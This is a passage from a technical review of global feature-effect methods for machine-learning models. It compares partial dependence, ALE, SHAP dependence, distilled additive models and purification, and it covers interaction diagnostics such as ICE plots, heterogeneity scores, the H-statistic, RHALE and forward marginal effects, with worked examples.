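| 4–6 | 10% | +1 | +1.5 | 11 |
| 6–8 | 30% | +1 | +0.5 | 12 |
| 8–10 | 60% | +1 | −1 | 10 |

The effect is a straight line in both groups, and the ALE curve bends and turns down at 8 only because the mix of cases changes. The model's prediction doesn't peak at 8 for anyone, though a reader would probably conclude from the curve that it does.

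The PD curve is straight, but its slope between 0 and 4 is +1, even though every case in that range belongs to the majority and has slope +2. The slope differs because the PD calculation also includes minority cases, which it moves to values where no minority case occurs.

Apley and Zhu advise against what they call a marginal plot, which averages the predictions of the cases near each value without taking differences. In the earlier Simpson's paradox example, a marginal plot jumps upwards between the two groups, although the model lowers the prediction for every case as the feature rises. ALE avoids this jump because it subtracts two predictions for the same row, which cancels whatever the other columns contribute.

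### Predictions where there are no data

PD keeps its weights constant by moving cases along the feature's range. If the features are correlated, many of the moved cases end up at combinations of values that the table doesn't contain. This is extrapolation, and Apley and Zhu demonstrate it with 200 cases and two features that are nearly equal in every case. On a scatterplot, the cases form a narrow band along the diagonal. The target is exactly $x_1 + x_2^2$, and the model is a regression tree with 100 leaves. The PD curve for $x_1$ at the value 0.2 comes about as follows:

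1. The calculation overwrites $x_1$ with 0.2 in all 200 rows and leaves $x_2$ alone.
2. A row in which both features were near 0.9 now has $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, far from any case in the table.
3. The tree returns a number anyway, namely the average target of the training cases in whichever leaf covers that corner. Those cases lie elsewhere, in the band.
4. The average counts this number as fully as the predictions for rows that stayed close to the data.

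The tree's predictions in that corner were much too high, so the PD curve was too high at small values of $x_1$. In the opposite corner they were too low, which lowered the PD curve for $x_2$. The ALE curves came close to the true line and the true parabola.

PD curves can be badly wrong even when the model predicts accurately. Apley and Zhu repeated the experiment 50 times with a noisy target and small neural networks, drawing a fresh sample each time. The networks explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, nearly the maximum possible given the noise. The ALE curves were good in every repetition, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Cross-validation can't detect the problem because the held-out cases come from the same narrow band as the training cases.

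The fitted models in these experiments have an interaction in regions with no training data, although the true function has none. Extrapolation can therefore lead an analyst to identify subregions that are only artifacts of the model.

Correlation doesn't always cause this much trouble. A regression with the right formula extrapolates well. Apley and Zhu also used boosted trees to predict which of 30,162 people in census records earned more than $50,000, and the PD and ALE curves were nearly identical. Each ALE curve took about 9 seconds to compute, compared with 9 minutes for each PD curve. ALE needs two predictions per case however many intervals it uses, while PD needs one for each point on the curve, which here meant 100 per case.

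### What ALE gives up

Each step of an ALE curve averages over different cases, so each step is meaningful on its own, but their sum over a long distance is not the average effect on any fixed group. In the table above, the ALE curve rises by 2 between feature values 4 and 10. Moving a majority case over that distance raises its prediction by 12, and moving a minority case lowers it by 18. The average over all cases is a rise of 6, as the PD curve shows.

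ALE also loses a property that PD has. If the model is a product of a function of $x_j$ and a function of the other features, PD recovers the function of $x_j$, up to a constant factor, even when the features are correlated. ALE is sure to do so only when $x_j$ is independent of the others. Apley and Zhu's example is $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The local slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$. Over the whole table $x_2$ averages zero, so the PD curve is flat. Among the cases with $x_1 = v$, however, $x_2$ averages $\rho v$, and accumulating that slope gives the centred ALE curve

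$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,(v^2 - 1).$$

(The 2016 text omits the factor ½, which the integral requires.) When the correlation is positive, this is a parabola that opens upwards, even though every local effect is a straight line.

Both curves are defensible. The flat one correctly shows the average over all cases. The parabola correctly shows that, among the cases that exist, raising $x_1$ tends to raise the prediction when $x_1$ is positive and lower it when $x_1$ is negative. Apley and Zhu call the choice "largely academic", because nobody should read a one-feature curve by itself when the interaction is this strong.

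### How Shapley values divide an interaction

SHAP dependence differs from PD and ALE in a more basic way, because a Shapley value isn't a slope or a difference between two settings of one feature. It is a share of a prediction, and the features in an interaction have to split what the interaction contributes. Hiabu and colleagues prove that they split it equally. In terms of the decomposition into main effects and interactions, the share of feature $j$ is

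$$\phi_j(x) = g_j(x_j) + \tfrac12\sum_{k} g_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \tfrac13\sum_{k<l} g_{jkl}(x_j,x_k,x_l) + \dots$$

This holds for the common version of Shapley values, which averages the unknown features over the whole table, as PD does.

In the sign-flip function that Herbinger and colleagues use, the slope in $X_1$ is +3 when $X_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise. The third feature has no effect, so only the order in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ are revealed matters. If $X_1$ is revealed first, the expected prediction doesn't change, because the two slopes cancel. If $X_3$ is revealed first, the slope is known, and revealing $X_1$ then changes the prediction by $3x_1$ or $-3x_1$. Averaging the two orders gives $\pm1.5\,x_1$. A SHAP dependence plot for $X_1$ therefore shows two lines with slopes +1.5 and −1.5, while the ICE curves and the regional PD curves have slopes +3 and −3. The other half of the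 interaction appears as vertical scatter in the plot for $X_3$.

Readers who treat these slopes as changes in the prediction will underestimate those changes by half, or by two thirds for a pure interaction among three features. Recomputing the Shapley values using only the cases with positive $X_3$ recovers the full slope, because the model has no interactions within that subregion.

The parts of a feature's Shapley value can also cancel. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with standardised features and a correlation of 0.3. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ contributes +0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero even though the local slope in $x_1$ is −0.4.

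The global SHAP curve averages the dots at each feature value. If the features are independent, the interactions average out and the result is the centred PD curve. With dependent features, the local mix of cases affects the curve, as it does in ALE, because the dots at $v$ belong to cases that really have the value $v$. The individual Shapley values still involve extrapolation because they come from averages over the whole table.

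### The best additive fit

A distilled GAM is a new model fitted to the black box's outputs, so it does not average local effects. When the features are independent, its curves are again the centred PD curves, because a sum of one-feature curves cannot reproduce any part of a pure interaction. When the features are correlated, its curves differ from the PD curves because they also include the part of the interaction that such a sum can reproduce.

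The product $x_1x_2$ shows how far this can go. If the two features are almost equal in every case, their product is almost the square of either one, and a sum of two parabolas will do nearly as well. The best-fitting curve for each feature is

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(v^2-1),$$

and together the two curves reproduce a share $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$ of the variance of the model's predictions. That is nothing at $\rho = 0$, 64% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 99% at $\rho = 0.9$. A GAM can therefore match a model almost perfectly even though the model consists of nothing but an interaction, and its curves still don't show any case's local effect, which is a straight line.

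A GAM trained directly on the outcomes absorbs interactions in the same way. Its curves show exactly how it predicts, but an interaction in the process that generated the data may have shaped them.

An extreme case needs only a redundant column. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent with mean zero, let the table also contain their total $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$, and let the black box compute $x_1x_2$ without using $x_3$. Since

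$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\big(x_3^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2\big),$$

a distilled GAM can reproduce every prediction exactly. It does so with a parabola for a feature that the black box ignores. The PD and ALE curves for $x_3$ are flat, as they should be.

In the 80/20 example with the minority gathered at the high end, all four methods give different curves. These are their centred heights at the middle of each stretch, with the actual local effects in the last two rows:

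| Curve | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ALE | −6 | −2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| SHAP dependence | −4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Best additive fit | −7.6 | −3.6 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Majority case | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Minority case | 12 | 6 | 0 | −6 | −12 |

From 7 to 9, the PD curve rises and the other three fall. All four are correct calculations on the same model and table.

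### A comparison on five data sets

Tan and colleagues compared their distilled curves with the alternatives on five tables: bicycle rentals, loans from an online lender, the UCI Magic table, pneumonia patients, and credit data from the scoring company FICO. The black box was a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. For each method, they added up the curves and measured the typical distance (root mean squared error) between that sum and the network's output. They called this error fidelity, so lower is better. The gradient method, one of the alternatives, multiplies the network's slope in each feature by the feature's value.

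| Curves | Bicycles | Loans | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, from trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled, from splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| PD | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| SHAP, averaged | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The columns have different units, so errors can only be compared within a column. The distilled curves have the smallest error in every column, as expected, because only distillation minimises this error. The size of the gap is more informative. It is large for the loans, where the PD curves are more than twice as far from the network as the distilled curves, and negligible for FICO. A small error doesn't guarantee that the curves match any local effects, as the example with the redundant column shows.

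Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) are more cautious in the study's later version, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. They replace the fidelity figures with accuracy (how well the summed curves predict the true outcomes) and stress that a model with interactions has no unique additive explanation. On simulated data with known interactions, all the methods absorbed part of the interactions into their curves, each a little differently, and the paper concludes that "all allocations are valid".

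The later version also measures how much error averaging adds. Individual Shapley values add up to the network's prediction for each case, and their error in predicting bicycle rentals was 0.37, about the same as the network's own 0.38. Averaging them into one curve per feature raised the error to 1.02. Distilled curves did little better, at 0.98, but adding pairwise terms to them reduced the error to 0.60. So on the bicycle data, the choice among additive methods matters much less than the restriction to one curve per feature.

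In another experiment, Tan and colleagues doubled the rentals in all rows with temperatures between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again. The curve for temperature acquired a bump in that range, as intended, but so did the curve for "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The second bump isn't necessarily an error in the explanation, because the retrained network may itself have spread the change over both columns. Still, nobody should interpret either curve without the other.

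In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) later tested explanation methods on models whose additive structure is known. They generated 2,000 formulas, trained GAMs and neural networks on real tables, and compared the contributions each method assigned to the features with the true ones. SHAP did best by a wide margin, but all methods got worse as the models gained features and interactions. The ranking doesn't transfer directly to global curves, because the test scores explanations of single cases and because it adds up the contributions of interacting features, so SHAP isn't penalized for splitting an interaction's effect equally among them. PD scored badly even on GAMs, but since it recovers additive functions up to a constant, part of that score may reflect the height of the curves rather than their shape.

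Carmichael and Scheirer also found that an explanation can predict outcomes accurately without being faithful to the model. Across their real data sets, the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1. This is a reason to prefer the 2018 fidelity figures to the accuracy figures that replaced them, at least for judging how well curves describe a model.

### Main effects in models with pairwise terms

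Some modellers add functions of two features to a GAM, which is also an alternative to drawing regional curves. The one-feature curves of such a model are part of its formula, but they still depend on a choice of average because, as the previous section showed, one can move part of an interaction into the main effects, or the other way round, without changing any prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. "Both are true" and "at least one is true" look like different kinds of interaction, but once each feature's own average effect has been taken out, the main effects are identical and the remaining interactions differ only in sign.

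Their remedy is purification, which moves everything that a single feature can account for out of the pairwise term. For tree-based models the pairwise term is a grid of numbers, and the algorithm works directly on the grid:

1. For each row of the grid, compute the weighted mean, subtract it from every cell in the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's feature at that value.
2. Do the same for each column and the other feature.
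3. Repeat until all row and column means are zero, then move the averages of the main effects into the constant.

The predictions stay the same throughout. With equal weights one pass is enough, and otherwise most of the movement happens in the first pass.

Purification makes the main effects unique only for a given choice of weights in the average. In the rentals model $100 + 4t + 20w - 3tw$, weighting by the actual share of working days gives the temperature curve its earlier slope of 1.86, while weighting working and non-working days equally gives 2.5. For a model with two correlated features, weights that treat them as independent lead to the centred PD curves, while weights taken from the joint data lead to the best additive fit.

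Lengerich and colleagues show that this affects real models. In boosted trees trained on California house prices, the raw interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the error. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value with many interactions, changed markedly after purification, and around a value of 50 its shape depended on the weights. This happened even though the training method fits the main effects first to keep them out of the pairwise terms. The curve for age in the same kind of model hardly changed.

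### Faithful to the model or to the data

These technical differences reflect a disagreement about what a global curve should describe. One position is that it should describe the model as a function, at any input one might give it. A feature that the model ignores should then have a flat curve, and the curves for an additive model should recover its terms. PD meets both requirements however the features are correlated. This position suits an audit in which unusual inputs are a real possibility, for instance because a lender is about to enter a new market. Even then, PD averages the predictions for unusual inputs with all the others, so the auditor would do better to look at those predictions separately.

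The other position is that a curve should describe the model on cases as they occur. Lengerich and colleagues hold that the true distribution of the data is the correct one to use. The best argument for this comes from Hiabu and colleagues, who point out that two models can agree on every case that can occur and still have different Shapley values for those cases, because the calculation includes predictions for cases that can't occur. The same is true of PD curves. Hiabu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used predictions for such impossible cases to hide a model's use of a protected feature.

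They also give the main argument against relying on the data alone. An explanation that uses only regions with data depends on how the features are correlated, and it can attribute a correlated feature's effect to one that the model ignores. The distilled GAM with the redundant column does this. ALE does not, because changing an ignored feature never changes the prediction, so every difference is zero. ALE is a compromise that takes its weights from the data and its differences from the model. The dispute extends to scores for a feature's overall importance. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, the two approaches often give drastically different scores when features are highly correlated, and both have serious shortcomings.

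Neither position is better in general, so the choice of method should depend on its purpose. PD has the right weights for estimating the average result of setting a feature to a new value in every case, provided that the model was trained on enough cases like the altered ones. ALE is better for showing how predictions respond to small changes among the cases near a given value, and it is the safer default when features are strongly correlated. A distilled GAM is appropriate for reproducing the predictions with a simpler model, and Shapley values are appropriate for dividing a single prediction among the features.

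None of these averages removes aggregation bias, but comparing the PD and ALE curves can help reveal interactions. If a feature has no interactions in the model, the two curves agree apart from small calculation errors, however strong the correlations. A clear gap is therefore evidence of an interaction, either among the real cases or in the empty regions that PD includes. Agreement is not evidence that interactions are absent. In the sign-flip function, for example, both curves for $X_1$ are flat despite its interaction.

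## Measuring how much a global curve hides

Measuring how much a global curve hides requires the local effects that it averages. ICE plots show these effects directly, and most numerical scores summarise their spread.

### Reading an ICE plot

If the curves in an ICE plot are parallel, the feature has the same effect on every case in the plot, whatever their shape. If the curves fan out, the effect is stronger for some cases than for others. Crossing curves also indicate an interaction, since parallel curves never meet, but the effects can still have the same sign. For example, the lines $2 + x$ and $3x$ cross at $x = 1$, and both rise. Conversely, a rising and a falling curve may be too far apart to cross within the range of the data.

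Centred ICE plots remove this ambiguity. Every curve starts at zero at the left edge, so its height shows how far that case's prediction has risen or fallen since the edge. Goldstein and colleagues drew such a plot for a neural network that predicts tasters' ratings of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The PD curve for pH was a rising line. The centred curves also rose for most high-alcohol wines, but for many low-alcohol wines they fell at first and rose only at higher pH. Between the lowest and the highest pH, predicted ratings varied by roughly 40% of the range of actual ratings.

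Goldstein and colleagues also marked each wine's actual pH with a dot on its curve. The rising part of the low-alcohol curves had no dots, so the model was extrapolating there, probably from wines with more alcohol. Without the dots, a reader would trust the rise as much as the fall.

A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height, usually after some smoothing, so parallel curves overlap in a single line. Below the slopes, Goldstein and colleagues plot their standard deviation at each feature value to show where they differ between cases. In their Boston housing model, the slopes for the age of homes were all close to zero up to an age of about 60, above which some were positive and others negative.

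They call such a stretch a region of interaction, and it can be very narrow. One of their simulated functions is

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10\,X_2\cdot[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and all features are uniform between −1 and 1. They trained boosted trees on 1,000 draws. The slopes in $X_3$ differed between cases only from about −0.025 to 0.025, because nothing about $X_3$ matters except its sign.

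None of these plots shows which feature is responsible for the differences. To find it, Goldstein and colleagues colour the curves by a second feature and look for a pattern. This is how they linked the effect of pH to alcohol and the effect of age to the number of rooms. With 13 features, each feature of interest may require up to 12 coloured plots. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the patterns become hard to recognise when the interactions are complex. If an effect changes sign only with a combination of two other features, colouring by either one alone may show only a mixture of positive and negative effects.

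### The heterogeneity score

Nobody can inspect hundreds of ICE plots, so it helps to have one number per feature. The heterogeneity score takes three steps:

1. Centre each ICE curve by subtracting its own mean, which gives the centred local effects $c_i(v)$.
2. At each feature value $v$, compute the variance of these effects around their average $m(v)$.
3. Average the variances over the feature values, and take the square root.

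With $n$ cases and $M$ feature values $v_1,\dots,v_M$, the formula is

$$\text{Het}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i(v_k) - m(v_k)\big]^2}.$$

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes the result as the typical deviation of a local effect from the average effect. The square root puts this deviation in the units of the output, such as rentals or log-odds.

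Take the 80/20 example, with slopes of +2 and −3 and a global slope of +1, and let the feature be uniform between −1 and 1 in both groups. A majority case deviates from the global curve by $v$ and a minority case by $-4v$, so the variance at $v$ is

$$0.8\cdot v^2 + 0.2\cdot 16v^2 = 4v^2.$$

The average of $v^2$ over the range is ⅓, so the average variance is 4/3 and the heterogeneity is about 1.15. The global curve is the line $v$, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58, which is half the heterogeneity. The curve therefore accounts for one fifth of the variance in the feature's local effects.

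The variance at a single value $v$ is less useful for finding where the cases differ. In this example the two slopes differ by 5 everywhere, but the variance is zero in the middle of the range and largest at the ends, because centring makes straight lines meet in the middle. The slopes in a derivative ICE plot don't have this problem.

Heterogeneity also makes estimates of the average itself less precise when the number of rows is limited. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* shows that the sampling variance of a centred PD curve at $v$ is the variance of the centred ICE curves at $v$ divided by the number of rows. With 100 rows, the standard error at the right edge of the 80/20 example is $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$, while it is zero for a feature without interactions.

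### Why the curves must be centred first

Without centring, the score would count differences that have nothing to do with the feature. Herbinger and colleagues state the requirement as an axiom, local decomposability. In the notation of the functional ANOVA decomposition, a local effect of feature $j$ may contain only the main effect of $j$ and interactions that involve $j$:

$$h(x_j, x_{-j}) = g_j(x_j) + \sum_{W} g_{W\cup j}(x_j, x_W),$$

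where $W$ runs over all non-empty sets of other features. The spread around the average then depends only on the interactions.

Raw ICE curves violate the axiom. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Centring the ICE curves for $x_1$ removes the separate terms $x_2$ and $x_3$ and leaves $x_1 + x_1x_2$. The correct heterogeneity is ⅓. Applying the same formula to the raw curves gives about 0.88, and about 0.58 even for the model $x_1 + x_3$, which has no interaction.

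Pinning the curves at the left edge would also remove the unrelated terms, but the result would depend on which edge was chosen. In the 80/20 example, pinning at the left edge doubles the score to 2.31.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that the local effects behind ALE and SHAP dependence also satisfy the axiom, at least after suitable centring. Each method therefore has its own heterogeneity score, and the scores can differ. A Shapley value contains only half of an interaction between two features, so the score for the 80/20 example is 0.58 with Shapley values and 1.15 with ICE curves.

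### The H-statistic

An older measure divides the interactions of a feature by the variance of the predictions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the fact that a model in which feature $j$ has no interactions is the sum of two PD functions, one for $j$ and one for all the other features together. The H-statistic measures how far the model departs from that sum:

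$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i\big[F(x^{(i)}) - F_j(x_j^{(i)}) - F_{-j}(x_{-j}^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_i F(x^{(i)})^2}$$

Here $F$ is the model, $F_j$ is the PD function of feature $j$, and $F_{-j}$ is the PD function of all the other features, each shifted to average zero.

The numerator is closely related to the heterogeneity score. Subtracting $F_{-j}$ from the model is the same as centring the ICE curve of each case, apart from a constant, and subtracting $F_j$ removes the global curve. The difference is that the H-statistic evaluates each case only at the feature value it really has. If the features are independent, $H_j^2$ is the squared heterogeneity divided by the variance of the predictions. In the 80/20 example, that is

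$$H_j^2 = \frac{4/3}{5/3} = 0.8.$$

A second version of the statistic can identify the responsible partner. It compares the joint PD function of two features with the sum of their separate ones:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i\big[F_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)}) - F_j(x_j^{(i)}) - F_k(x_k^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)})^2}$$

Friedman and Popescu tested the one-feature and pairwise statistics on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, of which only eight affected the target. The first three features had a three-way interaction, and the fourth interacted with the fifth. The one-feature statistic was clearly raised for these five features and for none of the next five. The pairwise statistic then showed that the first feature interacted with the second and third, and the fourth with the fifth. A three-feature version confirmed that the first three act jointly.

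The pairwise version can still miss an interaction between two features, because it averages over all the others. In Liu and Hiabu's function $X_1^2X_2(1+X_3)$, the factor $1+X_3$ averages to zero, so the joint PD function of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is flat even though the two features interact. In a fitted model, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero, so their ratio could take almost any value.

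The main weakness of the H-statistic is that it has no natural threshold. It is zero without interactions, but Herbinger and colleagues note that it is unclear which values count as high. Choosing a threshold is harder still because the denominator includes variance from unrelated features. If the model in the 80/20 example also contained an independent feature whose effect had a variance of 15, $H_j^2$ would fall from 0.8 to 0.08, although the global curve would be as wrong as before for every case. The pairwise version divides by the variance of the joint PD function alone, so a pair of unimportant features can score highly. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead when only influential interactions matter.

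This may help to explain why two analyses of the Boston housing data differ on whether the age of homes interacts with other features. Friedman and Popescu found strong evidence of interactions for five features, including the number of rooms and air pollution, but not for age. Goldstein and colleagues found that the effect of age changes sign between tracts. The two teams used different models. Age also has a small effect on prices compared with other features, so even a complete reversal of that effect adds little to the variance of the predictions.

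Heterogeneity scores have no built-in threshold either. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* considers splitting the data only for features whose score is at or above the median, which selects about half of them even in a nearly additive model, although a later step can reject the splits. But these scores are easier to judge than $H^2$ because they have units. Someone who runs a bicycle scheme can decide whether a typical error of 10 rentals matters much more easily than whether an $H^2$ of 0.1 does.

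### The spread of slopes along an ALE curve

ICE curves and PD functions both rely on predictions for altered cases that may be far from the data. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) measures heterogeneity without altered cases. Its method, robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE, computes the model's slope at each case's actual feature values and divides the feature's range into bins. It reports the mean and standard deviation of the slopes in each bin and accumulates the means into an ALE curve.

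In the 80/20 example with the minority gathered at high feature values, the standard deviation of the slopes in a bin is $5\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the minority's share of the cases in that bin. It is zero between 0 and 4, where there are no minority cases, so the ALE curve is exact for every case in that range. It then rises to 1.5, 2.3, and finally 2.4 in the last bin. The ALE curve turns down in that last bin although no individual case's curve has a peak, and the high standard deviation gives readers a reason to distrust the turn.

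This calculation depends on the width of the bins. A narrow bin may contain too few cases for a reliable estimate. In a wide bin, the slope of the average curve may change, and the standard deviation will count this curvature as heterogeneity. For example, the model $x^2$ treats every case alike, so its true heterogeneity is zero, but in a single bin from 0 to 1 its slopes run from 0 to 2 and have a standard deviation of 0.58. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues prove that the variance in a bin equals the true variance between cases plus an error from this curvature.

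RHALE therefore chooses the boundaries $z_0 < \dots < z_K$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1 - \alpha\,\frac{n_k}{n}\Big)\,\hat\sigma_k^2\,(z_k - z_{k-1}),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases in bin $k$ and $\hat\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of their slopes. The true variance between cases contributes the same total however one draws the boundaries, so a small sum means little error from curvature. The factor with $\alpha$, typically 0.2, gives a discount to well-filled bins, and each bin must hold a minimum number of cases, typically a twentieth of the table. An algorithm finds the best boundaries on a fixed grid in a few seconds, since it computes the slopes only once.

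In the main experiment, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is almost equal to $x_1$, and $x_3$ is independent. The output rises with the sum $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches ½, falls back to zero by the time it reaches 1, and stays there. Because $x_2$ is so close to $x_1$, the slope in $x_1$ across the data is +1 up to 0.25, −1 from there to 0.5, and zero after that. RHALE recovered this curve, showed no heterogeneity, and used three bins, one for each straight piece. The PD curve had the wrong shape, and the ICE curves differed from each other. With an added interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, RHALE gave the correct average effect and spread for all three features, while PD and ICE were correct only for $x_3$.

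The ICE curves arguably described the function correctly, since it does contain an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The value of $x_1$ at which the output turns depends on $x_2$. But this interaction makes no difference among cases in which the two features are nearly equal. RHALE's result is better for someone who wants to know about cases that occur.

The team also compared the automatic bins with equal ones, using 500 cases and a function made of five straight pieces, and repeated the test 30 times. The automatic bins gave better estimates of the mean slope and the spread than equal bins did, however many equal bins were used. With a smoothly curved function, the automatic bins did nearly as well as the best number of equal bins, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance.

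Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues acknowledge that the standard deviation in RHALE measures the amount of heterogeneity but not its type. They add a plot of the distribution of slopes in each bin, but these plots don't show whether the cases with steep slopes in one bin resemble those with steep slopes in the next.

The second limit is that exact derivatives miss jumps. The team applied RHALE to Goldstein's function with the term $10\,X_2\cdot[X_3\ge0]$ and found a flat curve with zero heterogeneity for $X_3$, which they took as confirmation that $X_3$ is unrelated to the output. But moving $X_3$ from just below zero to just above it changes a prediction by $10X_2$, which can be almost 10 in either direction. The derivative misses this change because it is zero on both sides of the jump. It would miss every change in a tree model's predictions for the same reason, since they change only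 in jumps.

### Forward marginal effects

A finite step can cross a jump. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend forward marginal effects for this reason, among others. The forward marginal effect of a case is the change in its prediction when its own feature value increases by a chosen step $h$:

$$\text{FME}_i = f\big(x_j^{(i)} + h,\; x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

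This is the difference between two points on the case's ICE curve, starting at the case's actual feature value. If the step is small compared with the feature's range, most cases stay close to the data.

In a paper on the R package *fmeffects*, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on the daily bicycle rentals and raised each day's temperature by 5 degrees. They left out 48 of the 731 days because the increase would have taken those days outside the range of the data. The model predicted 307 more rentals on average, but 2,699 more for one day with a temperature of 8 degrees.

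The package reports the standard deviation and quartiles of the effects next to their average, and a large spread suggests that the average describes few cases well. For a step of one degree, the average effect was 58 rentals, the standard deviation was 165, and the middle half of the effects ran from −20 to 108, so the direction of the effect isn't the same for all days. By contrast, changing the year from 2011 to 2012 added 1,791 rentals on average, and the middle half of the effects ran from 1,422 to 2,194.

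However, this spread can come from curvature as well as interaction, because the cases start from different feature values. If every case follows the same curve $x^2$, a step of 1 raises the prediction by 1 for a case at 0 and by 5 for a case at 2. Löwe and colleagues divided the days at about 16 degrees and found average effects of +728 rentals on the cooler days and −196 on the warmer ones. This division accounts for about 57% of the variance of the effects, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations. A single bent curve that applies to every day could produce all of that 57%. Centred ICE curves avoid this problem because they compare all cases at the same feature value.

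A forward marginal effect also leaves out what happens between the start and the end of the step. The non-linearity measure checks whether a straight line would be a fair description:

$$\text{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \big[f(t) - g(t)\big]^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big[f(t) - \bar f\,\big]^2\,dt}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the prediction after a fraction $t$ of the step, $g(t)$ is the straight line between the first and last predictions, and $\bar f$ is the mean prediction along the way. The non-linearity measure is 1 when the path is straight, 0 when the line fits the path only as well as the mean does, and negative when it fits worse. For the curve $x^2$, the measure is 0.625 for a step from 0 to 1 and −5 for a step from −1 to 1, even though the effect of the second step is zero.

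Löwe and colleagues also changed two features at once, raising the temperature by 5 degrees and lowering the humidity by 10 percentage points. The average effect was 414 rentals, almost exactly the sum of the separate averages, 307 and 108. They conclude that there is no additional interaction on average, though interactions on individual days could still be large and cancel out. The average non-linearity measure was only 0.36, so a straight line would poorly summarize the combined change on a typical day.

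### Importance against heterogeneity

With a dozen or more features, an analyst has to decide which ones to examine first. *Effector*, the package by Gkolemis and colleagues, plots each feature as a point, with importance (the standard deviation of the global curve) on the horizontal axis and heterogeneity on the vertical axis. Both scores are in the units of the output. For methods based on slopes, the package converts to these units by multiplying by the feature's standard deviation.

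For the neural network trained on hourly bicycle rentals, the hour has the highest values on both axes, with an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. If we add the squares, as in the 80/20 example, the global curve misses about 38% of the variance of the hour's local effects. The heterogeneity is also well above the network's prediction error of about 54 rentals, so the global curve typically differs more from the hour's local effects than the network's predictions differ from actual rentals.

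The position of a feature in the plane suggests what to do with it:

- **Near the origin:** the feature has little effect on any large group of cases, and one can usually ignore it.
- **Bottom right:** the feature matters and acts similarly on most cases, so a single global curve is adequate.
- **Top right:** the feature matters, but its curve is wrong for many cases. Gkolemis and colleagues recommend starting the search for subregions here.
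- **Top left:** the global curve is nearly flat because strong local effects cancel.

Features in the top left corner are the easiest to neglect, since Gkolemis and colleagues advise starting at the top right and moving towards less important features. In the sign-flip function with slopes of +3 and −3, $X_1$ has an importance of zero and a heterogeneity of 1.73. Ranking features by importance would put it last, next to the feature the model ignores. Ranking them by the square root of importance squared plus heterogeneity squared would avoid this.

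### What each diagnostic can detect

The table compares the diagnostics by the differences between cases that they can reveal. "Location" means where along the feature's range the effects differ.

| Diagnostic | Opposite signs | Different slopes | Different curvature | Location | Responsible partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE plot | Hard to see | Hard to see | Yes | Roughly | Only by colouring |
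| Centred ICE plot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Only by colouring |
| Derivative ICE plot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by colouring |
| Heterogeneity score | Counted, not identified | Counted, not identified | Counted, not identified | No | No |
| H-statistic | Counted, not identified | Counted, not identified | Counted, not identified | No | Yes, in the pairwise version |
| RHALE | Yes, within a bin | Yes, within a bin | No | Yes, except at jumps | No |
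| Forward marginal effects | Yes, for the chosen step | Mixed with curvature | Through the non-linearity measure | If plotted against the feature | No |

It is sensible to select features using the scores, then look at their centred and derivative ICE plots. For strongly correlated features, RHALE is safer because the ICE curves may reflect extrapolation.

### Small groups with large errors

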